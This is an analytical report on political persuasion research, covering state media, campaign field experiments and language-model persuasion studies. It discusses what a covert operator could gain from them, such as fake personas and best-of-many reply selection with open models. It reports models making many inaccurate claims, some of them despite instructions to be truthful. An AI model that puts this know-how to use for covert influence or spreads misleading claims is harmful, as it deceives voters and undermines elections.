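*Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark* (2020) describes the experiment closest to the IRA's campaign, a randomized trial by RAND, an American research institute, and IREX, a non-profit that teaches media literacy. Participants saw actual Russian propaganda from social media. It drew strong partisan reactions, and some groups were willing to "like" and share it. A short media literacy video, or a label naming the source, made certain groups less willing to like it. The trial supports the idea that IRA staff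 knew how to write for partisans. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because a Republican who likes a post about border security probably favoured border security already.

Larger changes in attitude appear in experiments with state news outlets. In *Questioning More*, Carter and Carter (2021) showed Americans content from RT, the Russian government's international broadcaster. This made them 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to support the United States giving up its role as a cooperative global leader. The effect appeared among both Republicans and Democrats, even when the researchers told them that the Russian government paid for RT. But the content did not change their views of American domestic politics or the Russian government.

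Chinese state media produced a still larger shift. Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the "China Model" Is Superior*, randomly assigned more than 6,000 people in 19 countries to one of four pairs of videos:

- two from Chinese state media
- two from the American government's outlets
- one of each
- two about nature

Of the people who watched the nature videos, 16 per cent preferred China's political system to America's, compared with 54 per cent of those who watched the Chinese videos. The Diplomat (2024) reports that preference for China's economic model rose from 30 to 58 per cent.

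The 38-point jump makes the change sound larger than it was. The average respondent went from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one, so many people must have crossed the midpoint without moving far. Respondents also knew little that could counter the videos. Mazzocco (2023) notes in *Chinese State Media Abroad* that 43 per cent of the people who saw only nature videos thought China had a democratic political system, and 48 per cent thought its citizens had a right to free speech. Europeans and North Americans were far less likely than Africans and Latin Americans to favour China, even after watching the videos.

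People who saw one Chinese and one American video still moved towards China, but by less than those who saw two Chinese videos. The American video may not explain the whole difference, because the mixed group also saw half as much Chinese material. The American videos on their own raised preference for the American model by only 8 points, but most people already preferred it, which left less room for a gain.

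All of these experiments showed people material they had not chosen to see, and someone who has just watched two videos praising China may guess which answers the researchers want. Mazzocco calls for research on whether the effects last. Without that research, it is hard to say how much of a 38-point jump would last until an election.

### Russian television in Ukraine

Differences in television reception provide a test outside the laboratory. In 2014, Russian analogue television spilled over the border into Ukraine, but terrain blocked the signal in some places, so one settlement could have a good picture while its neighbour had none. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) used these differences to study Ukraine's presidential and parliamentary elections that year, soon after Russia annexed Crimea. They compared results from individual polling precincts and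 surveyed residents about what they watched and thought.

Russian television substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates. The researchers considered whether it had merely brought existing supporters to the polls, but concluded from their survey that it had changed people's attitudes. They assumed that settlements with and without a signal were otherwise alike. That assumption is easier to accept for a television signal than for a list of Twitter accounts, because reception depended on the terrain, which nobody chose.

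The effect depended on people's earlier views. Voters with a history of supporting pro-Russian candidates moved further in that direction, while those hostile to Russia either did not move or moved away. The total effect of a broadcast therefore depends on the mix of people who receive it. In an invented district of 100 voters, 60 sympathetic and 40 hostile, the average would rise by 1.8 points if the sympathetic voters moved 5 scale points towards Russia and the hostile voters moved 3 points away. With 40 sympathetic voters and 60 hostile ones, it would rise by only 0.2 points, although everyone reacted just as strongly. In both districts, the two groups would end up 8 points further apart. In *When does Russian propaganda work*, Peisakhin and Rozenas single out this polarization as the most important finding for other countries.

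The Ukrainians whose opinions shifted were already sympathetic, like the Republicans who followed IRA accounts, but their views were probably less fixed. They were voting just after their president had abandoned office, so even a loyal pro-Russian voter may have had a real choice to make.

Maschmeyer, Abrahams and colleagues (2025), in *Donetsk don't tell*, compared television with social media using a survey of 903 Ukrainians, conducted before the full-scale invasion of 2022. They asked about 15 false or misleading stories that Russia was promoting, such as the claim that the United States had a network of biological laboratories in Ukraine. Regular viewers of three channels owned by Viktor Medvedchuk, an ally of Vladimir Putin, were significantly more likely to agree with 14 of the 15. For people who followed partisan channels on Telegram and YouTube, this was true of only one story.

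Sample size does not explain the gap of 14 to 1. Only 114 people used the partisan social media channels, but the viewers of Medvedchuk's channels were not much more numerous, at about a fifth of respondents. The content may explain part of the gap, since only about 18 per cent of the Telegram messages the researchers examined carried any of the 15 stories. The five anonymous Telegram channels also had about 428,000 subscribers between them, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's population.

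Viewers may have chosen Medvedchuk's channels because they already agreed with them. For all 15 stories, more people agreed with the story than recalled hearing it before. Even if television caused the whole difference, the effect was modest, since regular viewers were 13 per cent more likely to want closer relations with Russia. Maschmeyer and colleagues point out that years of such broadcasting failed to turn Ukrainian opinion or policy towards Moscow.

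### State media and the public at home

Governments usually have more control over what their own citizens see, and measured effects at home can be large. During the 1999 Russian parliamentary election, about three-quarters of the population could receive the only national television channel independent of the government. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared places with and without the channel and found that access cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points. People without the channel still had newspapers and conversation, so this was the effect of adding one more broadcaster with a different account of the news.

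For *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) showed more than 6,800 people in China nationalist clips from television dramas, newscasts and state-backed social media accounts. They found that the clips influenced viewers, which they attributed to the clips' emotional pull. Some political scientists hold instead that such propaganda only demonstrates the state's power and convinces nobody. As in the RT and 19-country experiments, participants were watching because researchers had asked them to.

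### What the successful cases have in common

Attention is the only condition present in every case where attitudes or votes clearly moved. People watched whole videos in an experiment, or could watch a channel at home for months or years. By contrast, the median Twitter user had no IRA posts in their timeline during the last month of the 2016 campaign.

Campaigns work better when people know little about the subject, but they can also influence people who know a good deal. The 19-country experiment fits this pattern, which may also explain why RT changed Americans' views on their country's role abroad but not on domestic politics, where they had opinions and experience of their own. Ukrainians, however, knew a good deal about Russia and the war, and Russian television still influenced some of them. Sympathy for the message mattered greatly in Ukraine, but RT changed the views of Americans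 in both parties. Competing messages weakened the government's influence in Russia and probably reduced the effect of the Chinese videos, yet Russian television had an effect in Ukraine even though the country had many channels of its own.

Most of these factors worked against the IRA's main effort. It addressed Americans on their own domestic politics during a presidential campaign, and its posts made up a tiny part of what they saw. An operator would have a better chance of shifting opinion on an obscure foreign policy question, or in a country where few outlets covered the subject.

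The clear cases of persuasion all involve broadcasters with known owners (RT, Chinese state media and Russian television) rather than invented people. RT still swayed Americans who had been told who funded it. Hiding the sponsor may therefore add less persuasive power than operators assume, although it can keep an account online and get it into groups that would exclude a foreign government. The television studies support the view that a state can move opinion when it holds an audience's attention for long enough, but they don't show that thousands of small accounts can do the same when each gets only a few seconds of someone's attention.

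## Why does political persuasion usually have small effects?

Election campaigns that work in the open, with far more money than the IRA had, also seldom change many people's votes or settled views, a pattern political scientists call minimal effects. Most of the evidence comes from American elections, where two familiar parties compete and voters hear a great deal about the candidates.

### From voter panels to field experiments

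The idea that political persuasion has small effects goes back to the presidential election of 1940, when Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed voters in Erie County, Ohio. The archive record of their *Erie County Study, 1940* lists four groups of about 600 people. The researchers interviewed one group every month from May to November and re-interviewed each of the others only once. Jeřábek (2000) describes how they classified voters by what happened to their preferences. "Constants" kept the same candidate, "crystallisers" began undecided and then chose one, and "waverers" left their candidate for a while but came back. Only "party changers" ended up on the other side. The campaign seemed mainly to activate or reinforce existing loyalties.

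A second panel study, in Elmira, New York, in 1948, suggested something similar. According to Wikisum's notes on the resulting book, *Voting*, potential Democrats tended to drift away over the summer if they were not thinking about class issues. Later in the campaign, people who moved to Harry Truman, the Democrat, gave class issues as their reason far more often.

Lowery and De Fleur point out in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* that some of the 1940 findings may apply only to an era before television, when most voters identified strongly with a party. Panel studies also cannot distinguish a campaign that has no effect from two opposing campaigns whose effects cancel out. Field experiments can, because researchers randomly choose which voters a real campaign contacts.

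### Forty-nine studies of real campaigns

Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 such studies in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Forty came from earlier research on letters, phone calls, visits, television commercials and online ads. In general elections, contact during the last two months had an average effect of zero on which candidate people supported. Their best guess is that this contact wins over 1 voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they think the evidence could support is 1 in 175.

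Earlier research gave only rough estimates of the effect of face-to-face conversation, which ought to be the most persuasive kind of contact. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO, a large federation of American trade unions. The organisation first recruited voters by post for online surveys, which covered many subjects so that people would not connect them with a later visit. Canvassers then knocked on these voters' doors and, once the right person had answered, delivered either a political message or a placebo message, chosen at random. The analysis compared only people who had come to the door, so everyone in the political group had actually had the conversation.

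Canvassers also adapted the conversation to the voter by asking which issue was most urgent for the person's family and which candidate the person preferred, then explaining the candidates' records on that issue. In surveys during the last two months before the 2016 election, the randomized experiments showed an average effect of −0.005 SD, or about a quarter of a percentage point opposite the intended direction, with a standard error of 1 point. When the researchers added their studies to the earlier ones on personal contact, the average effect was 0.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 1.7.

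Poor canvassing does not explain this result. The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, and raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 points in 2016.

Kalla and Broockman did find effects in general elections when campaigns contacted people early and surveyed them straight away. In four studies, they could also check what happened later.

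| Election and method | Early contact, immediate survey | Early contact, later survey | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, letters | +3.0 points | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Governor, television ads | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Ohio Senate seat, canvassing | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislature, canvassing | +5.8 | +1.9 | not tested |

All four immediate effects are statistically significant, and none of the other figures is.

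More rarely, campaigns also persuaded voters when the opposing candidate had taken an unusually unpopular position and the campaign invested heavily in finding voters who would care. In 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed Oregon voters to find people who shared its view. Many did not realise that their Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The group sent them letters explaining this, which shifted the vote among them by about 4 points. Few campaigns can copy this, since most voters do not answer surveys and few senators hold positions so unpopular with their own supporters.

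In 2016, Working America used early experiments to find responsive voters. In North Carolina, its flyers about the governor's support for an unpopular law on transgender people's use of bathrooms appeared to win over Black voters and put off white ones, which it had not expected. It then took many white voters off its lists. In a plain-language summary, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, Kalla and Broockman credit this kind of targeting with 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. But the estimates after retargeting did not come from randomized experiments, and the researchers warn that the late effects they found could be flukes.

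### Large tests of advertising

Kalla and Broockman had little evidence about television and online advertising. Later studies provide much more, though many tested the ads in surveys.

*The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people. Over 29 weeks between March and November, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch either campaign ads or a car insurance commercial. On average, an ad moved opinion of the candidate it targeted by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

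Some experiments found much larger effects, in both directions. The largest positive effect was 0.43 points on the five-point scale, according to the paper's *Errata*, which left its conclusions unchanged. But the results varied hardly more than they would by chance. If journals had published only the significant ones, readers would have seen a few large effects and might have invented theories about why those ads worked.

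American campaigns' own tests give slightly higher averages. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers all the candidate ads that 51 campaigns, all Democratic or left-leaning, tested with one company in 2018 and 2020. There were 617 ads, tested in 146 experiments with over 500,000 respondents. The average ad moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The researchers measured these effects by asking people how likely they were to vote for a candidate and rescaling the answers to run from 0 to 100. The results were similar when they converted the answers into vote shares.

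Those respondents answered right after watching the ads. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that such tests probably overstate the effect of ads in a real election, because they isolate a message from everything that competes with it.

Field experiments on social media also found small effects. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned precincts to Facebook and Instagram ads that appeared on screens 1.1 million times, and found a very small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million programme that showed anti-Trump and pro-Biden ads to voters in five battleground states for eight months. The programme aimed to change votes, but the researchers measured turnout. They found no average effect, though turnout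 rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell among those who leaned towards Donald Trump.

In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual design by working with Meta to remove all political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Those who lost the ads did not differ detectably from the others in their opinion of Trump, turnout, knowledge or polarization. For opinion of Trump, the data rule out an effect larger than 0.024 SD, a far stricter limit than the 0.2 SD in the study of Russian trolls.

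The result for votes is less precise. The researchers estimate that six weeks of Facebook ads gained a user's own party 2 net votes per 100 people, counting a person who switches sides as two votes. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2, which is compatible with no effect but also with one large enough to be valuable to a campaign.

### Party loyalty and old news

Kalla and Broockman attribute the weak results in general elections partly to party labels. A voter who knows nothing else about a Senate candidate still knows the candidate's party. Fewer Americans now hold views that conflict with their party's, so learning more about a candidate's positions usually gives voters another reason to vote as they already intended.

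In North Carolina, canvassers left flyers about two other races after talking about the presidency and the Senate. The flyers moved support by about 4 points in the governor's race, where candidates had party labels, and by about 9 points in a state supreme court race, where they had none. This fits the theory, but the difference could be due to chance, and some people may have answered the survey with the flyer in front of them.

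If party loyalty were the main obstacle, independents should be much easier to persuade than party supporters, but the evidence for that is mixed. Hewitt and colleagues found somewhat larger effects among independents, Kalla and Broockman found no consistent effect among them, and Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found no significant difference between the two groups.

Political messages may also have small effects because voters already know much of what they say. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tested 291 messages on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential race. Information about the candidate people knew less well persuaded them more. Voters had already watched Trump as president for almost four years, and Kalla singles out specific facts about Biden as persuasive in an interview with Grossmann, *When Information About Candidates Persuades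 Voters*.

A new fact changes a voter's opinion of a candidate less when the voter already knows a lot about that candidate. Suppose the opinion is the average of everything the voter has learned, with each fact scored from 0 to 100. Someone who knows four facts that average 40 and then learns one worth 90 moves to 50. Someone who already knows 99 facts with the same average moves to only 40.5. Both voters treat the new fact the same way, so stubbornness or loyalty isn't needed to explain the difference.

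What better persuaders could achieve depends partly on why voters resist persuasion. Well-informed voters might still respond to a fact that is new to them, but blindly loyal voters would not. The 2020 experiments suggest that a lack of new information explains much of the resistance, though loyalty may also contribute.

### Attention and the wrong audience

Inattention explains part of the gap between surveys and real campaigns. In Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's surveys, more than nine in ten people assigned to a campaign ad remembered seeing one. In the run-up to the 2020 election, political ads appeared in the median Facebook user's feed about nine times a week, but they were mixed in with other content and users could ignore them. Inattention cannot explain the canvassing results, though, because those voters talked with canvassers at the door.

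Many messages also go to people who already agree. Some social media users choose to follow partisan accounts that share their views, as the IRA's mostly Republican audience did. In 2020, advertisers also mostly reached their own side. Of the presidential ads that Democrats saw on Facebook, 92 per cent favoured the Democrats, and Republicans also saw mostly their own party's ads. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. Campaigns had good reason to target supporters, since 46 per cent of the presidential ads that users saw asked for donations and only 26 per cent tried to persuade. The study by Allcott and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence about how campaigns used Facebook than about what a campaign could achieve by aiming every ad at undecided voters.

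Working America chose voters it hoped to persuade, but close to the election it still had no average effect. Choosing a better audience makes persuasion easier but does not guarantee it.

### Messages from the other side

Rival campaigns can cancel each other out. If one side wins over 20 voters in every 1,000 and the other wins 20 back, the totals do not change, but either side would lose votes if it stopped campaigning. For decades this was a standard objection to the claim that campaigns have minimal effects.

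In experiments that assign individuals at random, the opposing campaign does not know who is in which group and cannot reply to one group alone. If a message worked and the opponent answered it everywhere, people who received the message would still support its side more than people who didn't. Kalla and Broockman found no such difference, so replies from the opposing campaign do not explain their result.

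The objection applies more strongly to the experiment that removed all political ads at once. On Facebook, the estimated gains for a user's own party were 2.3 net votes per 100 Democrats and 1.3 per 100 Republicans, neither statistically significant. If both gains were real and the electorate were evenly divided, the Democrats would gain only 0.5 net votes per 100 people. A fake campaign that pushed in one direction without an organised opponent would not have its gains offset in this way.

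Competition can also weaken a message before it has any effect. An ad about crime works partly by bringing crime to mind when people choose a candidate. By October, the news and both campaigns have already brought every major issue to mind, so one more reminder adds little. Kalla and Broockman do not think too much campaign contact explains the small effects, because most voters had no other visit from a persuasive canvasser and contact still worked in hard-fought primaries.

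### Decay

Researchers use "retention" to mean the share of an immediate change that remains at a later survey. In the four studies that tested early contact, retention ranged from zero to about a third. The television ads in the race for governor lost their effect within a week.

Forgetting does not fully explain these small effects. If people only forgot, a fresh message in October should work as well as one in June, but in three of the four studies a late message had no significant effect even at first. Kalla and Broockman infer that voters return to their usual side as the election approaches and are then hard to persuade.

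The advertising tests only partly support that idea. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested seven ads in more than one week and found that each worked about equally well each time. In one of their statistical models, the effect on voting intentions fell by 0.9 points a month, but most of their models showed no clear decline. Hewitt and colleagues found that ads had less effect on how favourably people saw candidates as election day approached, but they did not find the same for vote choice. The claim that persuasion fades quickly therefore has better support than the claim that late messages fail from the start.

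### Where campaigns do better

Kalla and Broockman find that campaign contact has clear average effects in primaries and ballot measures (votes on a proposed law). Party labels don't distinguish the options in these contests, and people often know little about them. The effects may also last longer. In Philadelphia, the estimated effect fell only from 11 points to 9 by the last week of the campaign, though the later estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

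The evidence from advertising is not fully consistent with this. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck estimated that ads moved opinions of candidates slightly less during the 2016 presidential primaries than during the general election, though the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps voters already knew the primary candidates from national television, as they would not in a typical race for mayor. If so, voters' unfamiliarity with the candidates matters more than the type of election.

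A study from Mexico fits that explanation. It tested Facebook ads about incumbents' performance before the 2018 municipal elections, which may well have told local voters something new. Allcott and colleagues compare it with their own study and report that it implies about 23 votes per 1,000 ad views, compared with less than 1 for theirs. The standard error is 14, so the true figure could be far lower.

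Most survey experiments ask for opinions on policy, which seem to behave differently from choices between candidates, as Kalla and Broockman note. People are probably easier to persuade on unfamiliar issues, as the RT experiment suggested. Early contact can also be useful to an operator who needs only a brief change, such as a better poll result in the week a party chooses its candidate.

### Small effects in close elections

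A very small average effect can still decide an election, as Coppock says of his own results in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020). He also says that television ads help candidates become known.

The figures from Kalla and Broockman show how close an election would have to be for persuasion to change the result. If a campaign contacts every voter in an electorate of 100,000 and wins over 1 in 800, or 125 people, the margin moves by 250 votes. That would have been enough to overturn Trump's 2016 lead in Michigan (about 200 votes per 100,000) but not in Wisconsin (770). At the most optimistic rate, 1 in 175, the margin moves by about 1,140 votes, enough to overturn both.

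The objection is sound, but it rests on the generous assumptions that the campaign reaches every voter, the effect lasts until election day, and the other side does not do the same. Few elections are that close, and campaigns rarely know in advance which ones will be. An operator who can contact people almost for free has less need to know, because they can afford to try everywhere. A "minimal" effect therefore means that few people change their minds, but the attempt may still be worth the money.

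### What a cheaper or more skilful sender could change

Language models could remove some of these obstacles, mainly those caused by the cost of reaching and studying voters. Working America paid for surveys and field experiments to find people who would respond, whereas a program can ask people about their concerns during the conversation. It can also return every week, which would help keep the effect from fading if people are merely forgetting, but not if they are returning to their party. Programs like this also make small contests affordable. Persuasion works best in these contests, but a race for a county court or a vote on a local tax may never have justified a team of paid writers.

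The cost of testing ads could also fall. Hewitt and colleagues calculated that campaigns should spend 10 to 13 per cent of their media budgets on finding their best ads. Popular theories about what makes an ad persuasive were almost useless as a substitute for testing, since only 1 of 39 comparisons gave a consistent result across elections. A model that can write a thousand versions gives a campaign more to choose from, but the returns diminish quickly. In the 2020 presidential race, the average ad moved voting intentions by 0.8 points, and the standard deviation of the ads' true effects was 0.3 points. If the effects follow a bell curve and testing is perfect, the best of 10 ads should move voting intentions by about 1.3 points and the best of 1,000 by about 1.8. To do better, a model would have to write kinds of messages that campaigns have not yet tried.

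Persuasion is also limited by how much time people have to read and what they have already heard. Automating the writing does not give people more time to read, and if every side does it, each message competes with more rivals. A Republican who has followed Trump for ten years will have heard most of what a persona can say about him. Responsive conversation does not solve the problem by itself. Working America's canvassers asked people what they cared about and answered accordingly, but still changed hardly any votes for president. However, they had only a short script and a few minutes at the door. A language model can draw on far more facts and keep talking for as long as the other person is willing, and in experiments chatbots have moved opinions by several points.

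## How far can a language model move someone who reads or talks with it?

In experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with a language model moves people by roughly 9 to 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a single message usually moves them by 2 to 7. Most of a conversation's effect disappears within a year. The participants had agreed to read what the model wrote, and most of the figures come from models that developers have since replaced, although researchers tested several newer ones in 2026.

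### The largest experiments

The largest body of evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which tested 19 models on 707 political issues in Britain. Its three studies had 42,357 different participants. News reports usually give the number as 76,977, which counts people again for each additional study they joined.

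Each participant first rated their agreement with a political statement by answering three questions on scales from 0 to 100, and wrote a short explanation. Most participants, chosen at random, then had a text conversation with a model instructed to persuade them to agree with the statement, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then answered the same three questions again. Conversations could last from two to ten exchanges and averaged seven over nine minutes, although participants would have been paid the same for stopping after two.

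The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so it excludes any change that comes just from being asked twice. It averaged 9.4 points across the conditions tested, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement.

### Size, training and instructions

Because chance also decided which model people met and what instructions it had, the researchers could measure what each feature added.

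| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

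Larger models were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.6 points, so a hundredfold increase would add only 3.2. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 by 10.5, although GPT-4.5 probably took about five times as much computing power to train.

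Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, made more difference. The two versions of GPT-4o in the table are about the same size and differ mainly in their post-training. The researchers also tried some training of their own, in three steps:

1. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move.
2. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
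3. The copy scored them, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

This most helped open models, which anyone can download and modify. In the July 2025 preprint of the same paper, the researchers report that it raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. An operator can run such a model privately, so no company can cut off access. But the method relied on tens of thousands of conversations in which researchers had measured opinions before and after. A covert operator usually sees only likes and replies, so might end up training a model to be popular rather than persuasive.

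Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect.

The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. The most successful told the model to provide facts and evidence, and had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques that campaigners rate highly did worse than that basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views. They may still work well for human canvassers, since people may find a machine's interest in their feelings less convincing.

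To estimate what an operator could achieve by using every method at once, the researchers selected the 500 conversations that their statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and moved those who were initially opposed by 26.1 points.

### Many claims, some of them false

The features that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it give more information. Hackenburg and colleagues counted 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

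Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate across all the models. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones did not persuade people more. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," said David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to keep producing claims probably runs out of accurate ones and starts making false ones, which wouldn't matter to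 an operator who doesn't care about the truth.

Later work gives stronger evidence that quantity matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) slowed some models down so that they took about 92 seconds over each reply and kept it to about 55 words, while others replied almost at once with nearly 300 words. The slower models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Slowing a model down changes more than the number of claims, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of quantity. But participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell much further than their ratings of how enjoyable or understanding their partner was.

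Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied.

Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive, however. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same instructions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 became somewhat more persuasive, but the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell by almost half. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which the model urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, were much more persuasive, but the model may have suggested this only once the person was already starting to agree. The study covered only two issues, so it does not overturn a pattern found across 707 issues,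 but it does mean that an operator cannot assume that a prompt that worked on one model will work on another.

### Candidates and a ballot measure

People usually hold firmer views about candidates than about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. In all three countries, the models moved voters towards the candidate they had liked less.

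In the United States, Donald Trump's supporters moved about 4 points towards Kamala Harris after talking with a model that favoured her, and Harris's supporters moved less than that towards Trump. The corresponding shifts in Canada and Poland were much larger, at about 10 points. The researchers also found large effects on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

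This resembles human campaigns, which persuade best when voters know little about the choice. Americans had watched Trump for nearly a decade and knew Harris less well, which may be why arguments for her had more effect. Mark Carney had led Canada's Liberal Party for only a few weeks before the election, and Karol Nawrocki, who won in Poland, had never held elected office. The ballot measure had no party label. But the researchers did not vary how well people knew the candidates, and the three countries differ in other ways, including how closely voters identify with a party.

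The content of the arguments also fits this explanation. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, facts and evidence about policy persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's personality. It also reports that in all three countries the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the accompanying commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, points out that the models did so despite instructions to be truthful.

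Rand, who worked on both papers, told Scientific American that the results go against the usual view that it is extremely hard to change people's minds about politics. A shift of 4 points is about three times the effect of the average campaign ad in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's surveys during the 2016 race. But Chen and colleagues object that such comparisons involve different participants, different years and different kinds of survey. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that participants knew the model would try to persuade them. Few targets of a covert campaign would know this.

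### Chatbots against ads and human experts

Chen and colleagues compared models with advertising more directly. In August 2025, they randomly assigned Americans to watch a short video ad, talk with one of four models, or watch an unrelated video. The ad and the models both argued that illegal immigrants should be allowed to pay the lower, in-state tuition fees at state colleges. The ad raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by 20.3. The models also did better than an ad on the minimum wage, but the figure for that ad came from an earlier survey.

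Real campaigns hardly change anyone's vote in a general election, and none would expect a one-minute video to win over 13.5 per cent of the public. The survey setting therefore greatly inflates the ad's effect, and probably the chatbot's too. The ratio between the two, with the chatbot about one and a half times as effective as the ad, is more likely to hold outside the survey than the chatbot's 20-point effect. But that ratio compares a 30-to-60-second video with a conversation in which the model typically wrote more than 600 words.

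In November 2025, the researchers tested newer models, which argued against whatever view the participant held. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7 per cent of people to its side, GPT-5 15.6 per cent, Google's Gemini 3 14.7 per cent and Grok 4 11.8 per cent. The researchers did not include an ad for comparison in this round. They also assigned the arguments differently, so we can't tell from these results whether the models had become more persuasive since August.

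The best evidence on newer models comes from a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Participants in Britain talked by text with either a model or a person, without being told which. The researchers measured all effects relative to a nonpolitical chat.

| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
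| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Language models | about 13 |

None of the people tested, including expert debaters and canvassers, was reliably better than the models. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before a second attempt, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the model would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, although mostly not by typing.

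Of the people who initially opposed the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with humans, depending on the group.

In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence. A conversation with canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased the average by about 7 pence. The models can therefore affect what people do as well as what they say, at least when the cost is small.

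An automated persona could not use the full advantage, because an account that answers every comment within a second, in 300 words packed with statistics, does not look like a person. When the researchers held models to human length and speed, participants rated them as more human, but the models were then only as persuasive as the coached debaters. That is still highly persuasive for a fake account, and an operator could run thousands of them at once.

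### What remains later

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) followed up with participants one month after their conversations with GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial shift in opinion remained, or about 3 or 4 points out of 9.

In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants from the newer experiments, most of whom had talked with a model or a person about ten months earlier. Of the roughly 4,000 people in the studies of political attitudes, 2,782 answered again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could easily be due to chance. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

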